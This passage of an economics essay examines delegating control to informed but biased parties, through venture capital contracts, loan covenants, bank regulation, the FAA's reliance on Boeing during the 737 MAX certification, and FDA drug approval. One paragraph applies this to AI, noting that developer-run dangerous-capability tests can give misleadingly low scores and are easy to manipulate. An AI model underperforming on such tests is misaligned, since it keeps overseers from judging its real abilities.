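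The objection weakens the theory's foundations more than its practical advice. Maskin and Tirole accept that the costs of writing contracts matter in reality, and Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, argues that theories of complete contracts can also explain authority and ownership. Maskin and Tirole's solution also requires people to assign probabilities to the payoffs of events they can't describe. Two firms that trade machine parts might manage that, but the directors of an AI company probably couldn't do it for a model whose abilities nobody has seen yet.

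### A founder with no money

Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, studied a founder with no money and an investor who cares only about financial returns. Besides money, the founder values things that can't be handed over, such as running the company or seeing an invention finished.

Suppose a project needs 70 from an investor, who will receive all the cash it produces. The founder values continuing at 30. After a year, both learn whether the project is in a good or bad state, which are equally likely, and the company either continues or liquidates, meaning it closes and sells what it owns. Liquidating brings in 80 in either state. Continuing brings in 75 in the good state and 40 in the bad one. With the founder's 30 included, continuing is worth 105 in the good state and 70 in the bad one, so the company should continue only in the good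 state.

An investor with full control closes the company in both states, because the investor gets 80 from closing it and 75 from continuing. In the good state, the investor gains 5 by closing and the founder loses 30. The founder would pay the investor 5 to keep the company going but has no cash.

A founder with full control wants to continue in both states. In the bad state, the investor can offer the founder money to stop, but the founder won't accept less than 30, which leaves the investor with at most 50 of the 80. The payment leads to the right decision, but the investor expects at most (75 + 50)/2 = 62.5 overall and so will not put in 70.

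If the founder keeps control in the good state and the investor takes over in the bad state, the company continues or closes as it should, and the investor's expected payoff is (75 + 80)/2 = 77.5.

| Who decides | Good state | Bad state | Investor expects | Founder expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Liquidate | Liquidate | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Founder, after renegotiation | Continue | Liquidate, founder receives 30 | 62.5 | 30 | 92.5 |
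| Founder in the good state, investor in the bad | Continue | Liquidate | 77.5 | 15 | 92.5 |

The arrangement that works depends on how much money the project needs. If it needs 60, an investor who bargained hard could recover the money under founder control, which the founder would prefer. If it needs 79, the investor could recover the money only under full investor control, and the two sides would have to accept some wasteful closures. Aghion and Bolton show more generally that the harder it is to raise the money, the more control the investor needs. A later comment on their paper, also called *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that the main result on contingent control requires an additional condition.

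A contract usually can't make control depend on "the bad state" itself, because a court couldn't verify it. The contract has to use a signal that tends to accompany the bad state, such as a fall in profits. Suppose this signal is wrong one time in five, in both states. After a false alarm, the investor takes over and closes a company worth continuing, which loses 25 in value. After a missed alarm, the founder stays in charge of a company that should close, but no value is lost because the investor can still pay the founder 30 to close it. On average, the total value falls from 92.5 to 90 and the investor's share from 77.5 to 75.

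The missed alarm does little harm only because the investor can afford to buy the founder out. Passengers can't pay an aircraft maker to ground an unsafe plane, so in such cases a missed alarm may be much worse than a false one.

Manipulation does more harm than honest mistakes. If the founder can always make a bad year look good, contingent control is the same as founder control. The investor then expects at most 62.5, so the project gets no money.

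### What venture capitalists write

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) examines the contracts for 213 investments that 14 American venture capital firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. The sample wasn't random, since it came from firms Kaplan and Strömberg had a relationship with, and most of the deals dated from the boom of the late 1990s.

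The contracts separate rights that ordinary shares bundle together: claims on profits, votes, board seats, claims on what is left after liquidation, and the power to force a sale. Many of these rights shift with events. Venture capitalists held a majority of votes in 53 per cent of rounds if the founders met all their targets, and in 69 per cent if the founders missed them. In one contract, the investors gained voting control if operating profit fell below an agreed level. In another, they gained three more board seats if net worth fell too low, and in a third, they gained a board majority if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. Some investors released money only after a patent or a successful clinical test.

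Control also shifts towards the founder. In 95 per cent of rounds, the investors' special shares turned into ordinary ones when the company went public on good enough terms, typically at three times the price the investors had paid. The investors kept their share of the profits but gave up their extra powers.

The kind of trigger varied with the right being shifted. About a fifth of the rounds included a clause that shifted board seats, and nearly all of these clauses took effect when the company failed to pay a dividend or buy back shares on time, which is the hardest kind of event to dispute. Financial results triggered a shift of board seats in only about 1 round in 200. Voting rights and claims on profits depended more often on results, sales targets or product milestones.

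Many contracts left what the triggers did not cover to people's judgment. In 61 per cent of rounds, neither side had a majority on the board, and outside directors acceptable to both had the deciding votes. Kaplan and Strömberg think it plausible that these directors side with the investors as the founder's performance worsens. If so, control still shifts with events, but through the judgment of directors whom both sides chose beforehand.

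In volatile and research-heavy industries, where results are a weaker measure of how well a founder is doing, contracts relied less on explicit performance targets for the founder's shares and made more of the shares depend on the founder staying with the company. In practice, those shares depended on the board's decision to keep the founder.

The pattern of control broadly fits Aghion and Bolton's theory. Venture capitalists were almost 30 per cent more likely to have voting control in companies with no revenue yet, and 20 per cent less likely when the founder had already built a successful company. Kaplan and Strömberg's evidence shows that sophisticated investors choose contingent control. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that contingent control works, because they did not measure how the companies fared.

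### What happens when lenders gain power

Loans provide better evidence on the effects of shifting control. Most bank loans to companies include financial covenants, which are promises to keep some accounting measure above or below a limit. A breach lets the lender demand immediate repayment in full, even if the borrower has never missed a payment. Lenders almost never do this, and instead waive the breach in return for concessions.

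Lenders fit the description of a safety-biased delegate because they gain nothing beyond their interest if a gamble succeeds and may lose heavily if it fails. In a 1994 model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, which Kaplan and Strömberg summarise, managers always prefer to keep going. The model therefore implies that lenders, who have little to gain from risk, should take control when performance is poor, and that shareholders should regain it when performance improves.

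Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, measured how a lender's power to intervene after a covenant breach affects a company's investment. Companies that breach a covenant are usually already in trouble, so comparing them with healthier companies would wrongly attribute the effects of that trouble to the lender. Chava and Roberts instead compared companies just above and just below the covenant's limit. If a covenant requires net worth of $1 billion, a company with $0.95 billion differs little from one with $1.05 billion, except that its lender can now intervene. In American loans from 1994 to 2005, a breach reduced investment by about 1 per cent of the company's capital per quarter, or 13 per cent of its previous investment.

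Companies cut investment most when their lender had most reason to be suspicious. Companies new to their lender cut it by 1.7 per cent of capital, while those with a long-standing lender cut it by 0.2 per cent. This suggests that lenders use their discretion, but Chava and Roberts warn that a fall in investment could mean that companies dropped either wasteful projects or good ones.

Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, examined American companies' filings from 1996 to 2008. Each year, between 10 and 20 per cent of companies reported breaching a loan covenant. In 2005, the lenders of one such company, Digital Generation Systems, let it keep its loan but cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by a percentage point and halved the amount it could invest. The company had strong cash flows the next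 year.

In a 2009 draft, Nini and colleagues found that the chance of a company forcing out its chief executive rose from about 1.5 per cent before a breach to about 4 per cent in the quarter after it. Cash flow, which had been falling for five quarters, rose over the next three quarters by 5 per cent of assets at an annual rate. Share prices did about 5 percentage points a year better than those of comparable companies. In their tests, the rebound was not explained by selection or by the recovery that companies often make without help after a low point. They conclude that lenders' actions raise the value of the average company in breach.

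*Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* notes that more recent work finds lenders can help shareholders by restraining managers, whereas earlier research suggested that breaches were costly to shareholders. The paper also notes that companies cut jobs as well as investment after a breach, and gains in share prices don't measure the harm to employees.

### What a trigger needs

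Both sides must be able to observe the trigger, and a court must be able to verify it. Chava and Roberts studied covenants on net worth and on the ratio of current assets to current debts because accountants measure these in a standard way, but "debt" can mean long-term debt, secured debt or several other things, depending on the loan. A trigger must also be hard to manipulate for the person who stands to lose control, and it must be correlated with the state that matters.

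No accounting ratio does all of this well, so the covenant system limits the harm from false alarms. Lenders set limits close to the borrower's starting position, typically within about one standard deviation of the measure's usual movements, and roughly a third of the companies in Chava and Roberts's samples breached them at some point. Such tight limits are tolerable because a breach only transfers a decision to the lender, who can look at the company and decide to do nothing. They would be ruinous if every breach led to liquidation. A condition that transfers a decision can therefore be much more sensitive than one that dictates the result.

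During the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the delay made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five classes by their capital, roughly the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts. Supervisors gain powers and duties as a bank moves down the classes. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital, and in the lower classes supervisors can make a bank replace its managers. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets, supervisors generally have 90 days to put it into receivership or justify another course.

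The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the scheme's first severe test. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that the scheme had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund, partly because capital tends to fall after other signs of trouble have appeared. Capital ratios are easy to observe and correlated with a bank's health. But capital falls only when the bank recognises its losses, and its own managers estimate how many of its loans will go bad. Much of the money may therefore be gone before the ratio crosses a limit. The office recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would force them to act earlier.

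Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when it collapsed in March 2023. Rising interest rates had reduced the market value of its bonds by about as much as its entire equity, but accounting rules allowed it to leave most of that loss out of its capital. Depositors noticed the loss while the bank's reported capital was still too high to trigger intervention by regulators.

Companies that breach covenants are usually far from failure, while banks that reach the lower capital classes are often close to it. This is probably due in part to the compulsory steps that Congress, which distrusted the supervisors' discretion, attached to each class. Such steps make false alarms more harmful, which is a reason to set the limits low. Supervisors could also have acted earlier on their own judgment, since examiners often saw problems well before capital fell, but they did not always do so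 forcefully.

For AI models, the most obvious trigger is a test of dangerous capabilities. The developer usually runs the test, and low scores can mislead, so it is easier to manipulate than a capital ratio and less closely correlated with the condition it is meant to detect. A test just before release also comes late, when withholding the model is already expensive. The contracts Kaplan and Strömberg read suggest relying more on people when measures are this poor. OpenAI and Microsoft did something similar in 2025, when they agreed that an expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence. Such a trigger is itself a delegated judgment, and its value depends on who chooses the panel and what the panel is allowed to see.

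## Aircraft certification at Boeing: an informed but biased delegate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, delegates much of the approval of new aircraft to employees of the companies that build them. About 1,500 people at Boeing have had this role. They know the aircraft far better than the FAA does, but Boeing pays and supervises them, and Boeing wants quick and cheap approval. The FAA uses them for their knowledge even though their bias works against its interests, unlike the bias of Rogoff's central banker, which helps the appointer.

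### Why the FAA relies on Boeing's engineers

Before an American manufacturer can sell a new airliner, it has to show that the design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate such findings to qualified people outside the agency, which it has done for more than 50 years. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that regulators in other countries do the same because manufacturers' engineers know the product and regulators have few staff. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

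The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to act on its behalf, some of them company employees and some independent consultants. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization program, which gives this authority to a company. The company runs a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. In the years of the 737 MAX, these employees were called authorized representatives. The change greatly reduced the FAA's role in approving them.

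The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing was small by comparison. An international review that the agency commissioned in 2019 counted 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programs, and some of these staff were new engineers with limited certification experience.

The program was meant to let companies approve only well-understood, low-risk designs, while FAA staff stayed directly involved in anything safety-critical or new. The safety record under delegation was very good, with a single passenger death on American airlines between 2010 and 2018. In January 2020, after the MAX crashes, a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary still recommended keeping the system and improving it.

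### How much freedom to leave a biased expert

Suppose the FAA must decide how often airlines inspect a certain part. The right interval, θ, is between 0 and 1 year, and the FAA considers every value in that range equally likely. A Boeing engineer knows θ but would prefer θ + b, because an aircraft that needs fewer inspections is easier to sell. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the interval chosen and the one it wants. Let b be 0.2 years, or about ten weeks.

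If the FAA ignores the engineer, its best rule is to require an inspection every half-year, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.083. If it gives the engineer complete freedom, every interval is 0.2 too long, and the loss is b², or 0.040.

The FAA can also let the engineer choose any interval up to a cap, c. The engineer then picks θ + b if that is below the cap, and otherwise picks c. The FAA's expected loss is

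b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives b² = (1 − c)², so the best cap is 1 − b, and the loss falls to b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.029. With b = 0.2, the cap is 0.8 years, and it limits the engineer's choice only when the right interval is longer than 0.6 years. The average of the values between 0.6 and 1 is 0.8, so the cap is the interval the FAA would choose if it knew only that the engineer wanted an interval longer than the cap.

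Or the FAA could keep the decision and ask for advice. It can't take precise advice at face value, because the engineer would add 0.2 to every figure. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that an adviser with a known bias can be believed only when speaking vaguely. Here the engineer can credibly say whether θ is above or below 0.1, and nothing more. The FAA responds with an interval of 0.55 or 0.05. An engineer who knows that θ is exactly 0.1 wants 0.3, which is equally far from both, while one with a higher θ prefers 0.55 and one with a lower θ prefers 0.05. Nobody gains by lying, but the FAA learns little, and its expected loss is 0.061. (With N possible messages the loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, and the largest usable N is the last one for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.)

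The ranking depends on the size of the bias:

| Arrangement | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom up to the best cap | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| Full freedom | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| Advice only | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Fixed interval | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Advice becomes worthless once b reaches 0.25. Giving the engineer full freedom beats advice until b reaches 0.289, after which the FAA does better with a fixed interval. The cap is best for every bias between 0 and 0.5. At 0.5 it leaves the engineer no meaningful choice, and the FAA may as well fix the interval at half a year. In 2002, Wouter Dessein generalised the comparison between delegation and advice, showing that an appointer should prefer to delegate when the bias is small compared with the appointer's uncertainty.

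Bengt Holmström posed this problem in 1977 and found that a single range of permitted actions was best in an example with quadratic losses. In 1991 Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed that no more elaborate scheme does better if the appointer can't pay the delegate according to the choice made. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives general conditions for a single range to be best, and shows that it is whenever the two sides' preferences are close enough. The appointer doesn't always need to know the delegate's exact bias. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) shows that one cap for all delegates is optimal, whatever their mix, if the appointer is sufficiently averse to large errors.

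For aircraft parts, an interval that is too long is plainly worse than one that is too short, but the example treats it as no worse. If errors on the long side are w times as bad, the best cap becomes 1 − b√w. With w = 4, the cap drops from 0.8 years to 0.6, although the engineer's bias hasn't changed.

All this assumes that the FAA will respect the engineer's choice. When the engineer picks 0.5, the FAA can work out that the right interval is 0.3, and will be tempted to change it. If the engineer expects that, the choice is only advice again, and the FAA's loss returns to 0.061. This is the same time inconsistency as in the flood plain example. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, studied an appointer who can't make a binding promise but deals with one delegate after another and has a reputation to protect. The best arrangements in their model resemble ones that organisations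 commonly use, including central control and delegation up to a threshold.

In the example, the engineer also knows θ from the start, but real engineers choose what to investigate. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2016) found that an expert who will make the decision learns only what serves the expert, whereas one who has to persuade someone else also learns what that person cares about. The example therefore leaves out an advantage of asking for advice instead of delegating.

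The FAA's limit on Boeing was also harder to apply in practice than a numerical cap. Anyone can see whether 0.9 years exceeds a cap of 0.8, but the FAA's limit depended on whether a design was new or safety-critical, which takes judgment and detailed knowledge of the aircraft. If the delegate makes that judgment, it also decides where the limit is.

### Formal and real authority

An official who signs whatever an expert proposes still has the right to refuse. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call this right formal authority. Real authority is actual influence over the decision, and it often belongs to whoever has the information.

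In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until somebody studies them. One project is best for the boss and another is best for the subordinate. At least one is so bad that neither would choose without knowing which is which. The boss identifies the projects with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise that probability by working harder. A boss who knows the projects picks the one that is best for the boss. If only the subordinate knows, the subordinate proposes a favourite, and the boss accepts because it is better for the boss than doing nothing.

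Suppose a favourite project is worth 100 to the person who prefers it and 100α to the other, so that α measures how closely their interests agree. Learning with probability E costs 100E², and likewise for e. When the boss has formal authority, the best efforts satisfy

2E = 1 − αe and 2e = 1 − E.

In the second equation, the subordinate makes less effort to learn when the boss knows more, because the boss will probably overrule any proposal. Giving the subordinate formal authority encourages them to learn more, but the boss then has to accept the option the subordinate prefers.

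| | Subordinate's chance of learning | Boss's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, boss keeps authority | 0.29 | 32.7 |
| α = 0.5, boss hands it over | 0.43 | 29.6 |
| α = 0.9, boss keeps authority | 0.32 | 41.6 |
| α = 0.9, boss hands it over | 0.35 | 42.3 |

With these costs the boss should hand over authority when α is above about 0.70.

A boss can also lose real authority without delegating anything. If the boss is so busy that E is only 0.05, the subordinate learns with probability 0.475. The boss then picks the project 5 per cent of the time and the subordinate 45 per cent, so the subordinate in effect makes nine out of ten decisions. Aghion and Tirole point out that such overload can be useful, because subordinates are more willing to work when they know nobody will interfere. But in their model, the subordinate's favourite project is always better for the boss than no project.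 A regulator can't assume this, because the design a manufacturer likes best may be worse for passengers than no new aircraft.

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested whether people hand over authority when it pays, using a version of this game played for money. One person in each pair first chose whether to keep the right to decide or give it to the other. Both then paid for a chance to find out which of many projects were good. The experimenters varied how closely the pair's interests agreed. Many participants kept authority even when giving it up would have earned them more. Those in charge worked harder than the theory predicted, and many subordinates worked less than was profitable for them, which made keeping control even costlier.

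Their reluctance might have come from fear of risk or distrust of the other player. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) tried to separate these motives from a taste for power. Participants stated how much effort they would require from another person before letting that person decide. Each answer implied that the participant was indifferent between two gambles, one that came with keeping control and one that came with giving it up. Later, participants put a cash value on the same two gambles with no decision rights attached. Someone who cared only about money would have valued them equally. On average, participants valued the gamble that had come with giving up control about 17 per cent more, so they had demanded a premium for giving it up.

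If the FAA's officials shared this preference for control, they would have delegated too little. But they kept delegating more of the 737 MAX's certification, which suggests that staff shortages and schedule pressure outweighed any such preference.

### The software that the FAA did not examine

The 737 MAX was the latest version of an airliner from 1967. Boeing built it to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it without simulator training. The MAX's larger engines affected how it handled close to a stall, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

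Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing 346 people in all.

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. They worried that calling it a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name inside the company but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. This description was effective partly because it was technically accurate. They checked the plan with an authorized representative, who agreed. The House committee found no evidence that the representative told the FAA about it.

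Boeing's engineers learned a lot about the dangers of MCAS. In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without reason, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's certification work assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The company recorded the finding in several versions of an internal document, and four authorized representatives knew about it, but Boeing never gave it to the FAA and no rule required it to. Representatives also raised concerns that did not leave the company. In 2015 one asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation.

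The most important change came on the morning of 30 March 2016, when the heads of the MAX program approved a stronger MCAS because test pilots had found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. MCAS could now activate at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The FAA official who agreed still thought MCAS was the weaker, high-speed version. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew of the redesign at the time.

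The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing in 2013, 79 of 91 by November 2016, and all 91 by March 2017, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

The two safety analyses that covered MCAS were among those the FAA had at first reserved for its own approval. In December 2016, the FAA accepted Boeing's analysis of the stabilizer and delegated approval of it to the company. In January 2017, it rejected the analysis of the automatic flight controls because some information needed correcting, but at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft on 8 March. The Columbian reports that the FAA engineer who reviewed one of the analyses recommended delegating it without knowing that MCAS had become more powerful.

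Some people at the FAA knew about the stronger version of MCAS, since the agency's test pilots flew with it in 2016. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators about the change many times. But the international review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe it. The reviewers also thought that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, spread across groups that did not share it with each other. During certification, the FAA wrote 88 papers on particular issues with the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS.

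Gates (2021), reporting on a later audit in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*, writes that the underlying flaw was the FAA's reliance on the manufacturer to identify significant changes from earlier models. Boeing did not list MCAS, so the FAA did not concentrate on it. In the inspection example, this would be like letting the delegate decide whether the cap applied.

The FAA had formal authority over the aircraft throughout and signed the certificate. People at Boeing had real authority over MCAS, though it is hard to say exactly who. The House committee found that the project's chief engineer approved the redesign without fully understanding the system. The representatives who had doubts worked under managers with a schedule to meet, and in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure". Boeing's procedures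 also made it hard for them to raise concerns directly with FAA staff. The company's knowledge was the reason for delegating, but it was scattered among employees who had little opportunity or incentive to pass it on.

The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames excessive delegation and Boeing's capture of the FAA. Its evidence of capture includes FAA managers overruling their own engineers in Boeing's favour, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787. If FAA managers also favour the manufacturer, returning decisions to the agency won't remove the bias.

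The international reviewers believed that closer review by the FAA would probably have caught the flaw if the agency's engineers had understood MCAS. But when batteries on the 787 caught fire in 2013, accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had missed the worst consequences of a battery fire and that the FAA had not noticed the omission in its review. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's draft review of how it had certified MCAS found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. That last finding seems to me the most troubling for anyone who hopes to supervise an expert by requiring a list of documents.

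### What changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, with MCAS redesigned to compare both sensors. The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which changed what the FAA must know and whom it relies on when it certifies aircraft.

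Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system that can alter an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, a description that closely fits MCAS. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features. The agency also regained a say in who may serve as a representative. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the law allows larger fines for companies that put undue pressure on their representatives. Earlier penalties had been small compared with Boeing's profits. The company paid $12 million at the start of a 2015 settlement covering 13 enforcement cases, when its gross profits over the previous five years exceeded $80 billion.

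These measures give the FAA more information and limit delegation more firmly, but the representatives still work for Boeing. In 2021 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that they were adequately independent. It also doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems there. The FAA accepted all 14 of its recommendations. The office still lists two as open, including one to update the rule on changed aircraft models, under which Boeing had certified the MAX as a version of the old 737.

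On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a nearly new 737 MAX 9, shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to allow a repair and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place, and Boeing had no record of the work. MCAS was a design failure and this was a production failure, but the FAA relied on Boeing's own checks in both cases. In October 2024, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that weaknesses in the FAA's oversight limited its ability to find and resolve production problems at Boeing. The FAA was also still struggling to deal with allegations of undue pressure in the company's factories.

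As part of its response to the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, a cap that was easy to check. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

The FAA has also taken back some delegated work and later returned part of it. Somebody has to certify that each finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing do this for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it allowed the company to resume for some of these aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. Boeing's wider authority to act for the FAA never lapsed, and in 2025 the FAA renewed it for three years. The alternating weeks give the FAA a regular supply of comparable aircraft that its own inspectors have examined, which it lacked with MCAS. If Boeing's representatives find noticeably fewer faults in their weeks,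 the FAA can use the difference to measure their bias.

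## Drug approval at the FDA: what a cautious gatekeeper costs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. A company tests its own drug, but the FDA's doctors and statisticians review the results themselves. Critics have long complained that the agency is too cautious.

A gatekeeper can err by approving a bad drug, which statisticians call a Type I error, or by rejecting a good one, a Type II error. When a bad drug harms people, some of the victims are identifiable, and newspapers report that the FDA approved it. Patients who die because a good drug came late seldom know that it would have saved them. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary published by the libertarian foundation FEE, calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard".

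Rogoff's central banker is chosen because they already dislike inflation. The FDA's caution seems to come largely from the job itself, since anyone who takes it will be blamed more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying or rejecting a good one.

### How strict the standard should be

In a typical trial, half the patients get the new drug and half get a placebo or the existing treatment. A useless drug will sometimes look good by luck, and under the usual standard it has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. For a trial of a given size, lowering that chance raises the chance of rejecting an effective drug, and vice versa.

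Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which standard would do the least harm for each of 25 leading causes of death. They measured the severity of a disease as

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people who have the disease),

where a year of mild anaemia counts as 0.005 of a year lived with disability and a year of untreated terminal cancer as 0.519. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same formula, applied to the side effects of medical treatment in general, gives 0.07, which they used as the harm per patient from approving a useless drug for any disease.

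If half of all drugs tested are effective, the expected harm per patient is

½c₁α + ½c₂β + the harm done by the trial itself,

where c₁ is the harm from a useless drug (0.07), c₂ is the severity of the disease, and α and β are the chances of approving a useless drug and rejecting an effective one. The trial does harm because some patients take a useless drug in it, or because everyone else waits for an effective one. That is a reason not to make trials enormous.

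Let m be the score an effective drug can expect, measured in standard errors (the typical size of the luck in a trial), while a useless drug can expect zero. The bar that minimises expected harm is then

z = m/2 + ln(c₁/c₂)/m.

If the two errors are equally harmful, the bar sits halfway between the two expected scores. If rejecting a good drug is worse, the bar is lower. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes m about 2.83, and the bar is about 0.6. A useless drug then has a 27.9 per cent chance of approval. For prostate cancer, the bar is 2.25, and a useless drug has a 1.2 per cent chance of approval.

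Those two figures come from an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015). The published version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. In the 2015 version, the usual 2.5 per cent is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases, including cirrhosis of the liver (where the best rate is 16.6 per cent), lung cancer (14.6), Alzheimer's disease (5.1) and ischemic heart disease (3.3). It is too lax for the other five, where the best rate is between 1.1 and 1.5 per cent: chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, breast cancer, diabetes, prostate cancer and chronic kidney disease.

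Suppose the FDA had to use one standard for both cancers, with each trial kept at its best size. The table applies three standards to 100 useless and 100 effective drugs for each disease. Harm is the number of wrong decisions multiplied by the harm each does per patient.

| Useless drugs approved | Pancreatic cancer: effective drugs rejected | Pancreatic cancer: harm | Prostate cancer: effective drugs rejected | Prostate cancer: harm |
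|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 28.1 | 20.0 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 2.5 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 27.9 | 1.2 | 2.8 | under 0.1 | 1.95 |

For pancreatic cancer, the usual standard does nearly five times as much harm as the best one. But applying the best standard for pancreatic cancer to prostate cancer would do about eleven times as much harm as necessary. Telling the FDA to be bolder, or more careful, with every disease would therefore help some patients at the expense of others. In Rogoff's model, the best degree of conservatism likewise depended on the economy.

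I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages. If only one drug in five is effective, the best rate for pancreatic cancer on the same trial falls from about 28 per cent to about 14. The calculation also treats breast cancer as a single disease and ignores that an easier standard would probably encourage companies to submit more useless drugs. However, the real standard is stricter than the model's, because the FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials, and a useless drug has only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both at 2.5 per cent.

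The FDA has four programs that speed up the review of drugs for serious conditions or accept indirect evidence of benefit, though Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the published descriptions about changing the statistical threshold. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the agency uses its discretion to accept a higher risk of failure in drugs for people with few other options, but has trouble explaining decisions that seem to differ from case to case. A published table of error rates would be easier to defend. It would be a rule that varies with circumstances, and someone would still have to choose the severity weights and estimate how many drugs work.

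### Reputation as a source of caution

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gave the fullest account of the FDA's caution in *Reputation and Power* (2010), arguing that the agency's power rests on its reputation among doctors, scientists, politicians, patients and the companies it regulates. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Kelsey became a national hero, and in 1962 Congress gave the FDA much stronger powers.

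An agency with such a reputation has good reason to wait. It can still approve a delayed drug next year with more evidence, but if it has to withdraw a drug it approved, it publicly admits a mistake. This gives the FDA a safety bias that nobody wrote into its mandate. It also gives the agency some protection against capture, because its staff have something to lose by pleasing a manufacturer.

The FDA's bias is against harm that people will blame on the agency, rather than all harm. When the victims of delay become visible, it speeds up. AIDS activists protested at its headquarters in 1988 to demand faster access to drugs, and Carpenter found in a 2002 study that the agency approved drugs sooner when the disease got more media coverage or had a wealthier patient organisation. Patients with an obscure disease and no lobby benefit less from this.

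The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that fear of blame has shifted the FDA's focus from promoting health to protecting it, so the agency now demands certainty that a product is harmless. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) point to behavioural biases that distort how the agency weighs risks against benefits.

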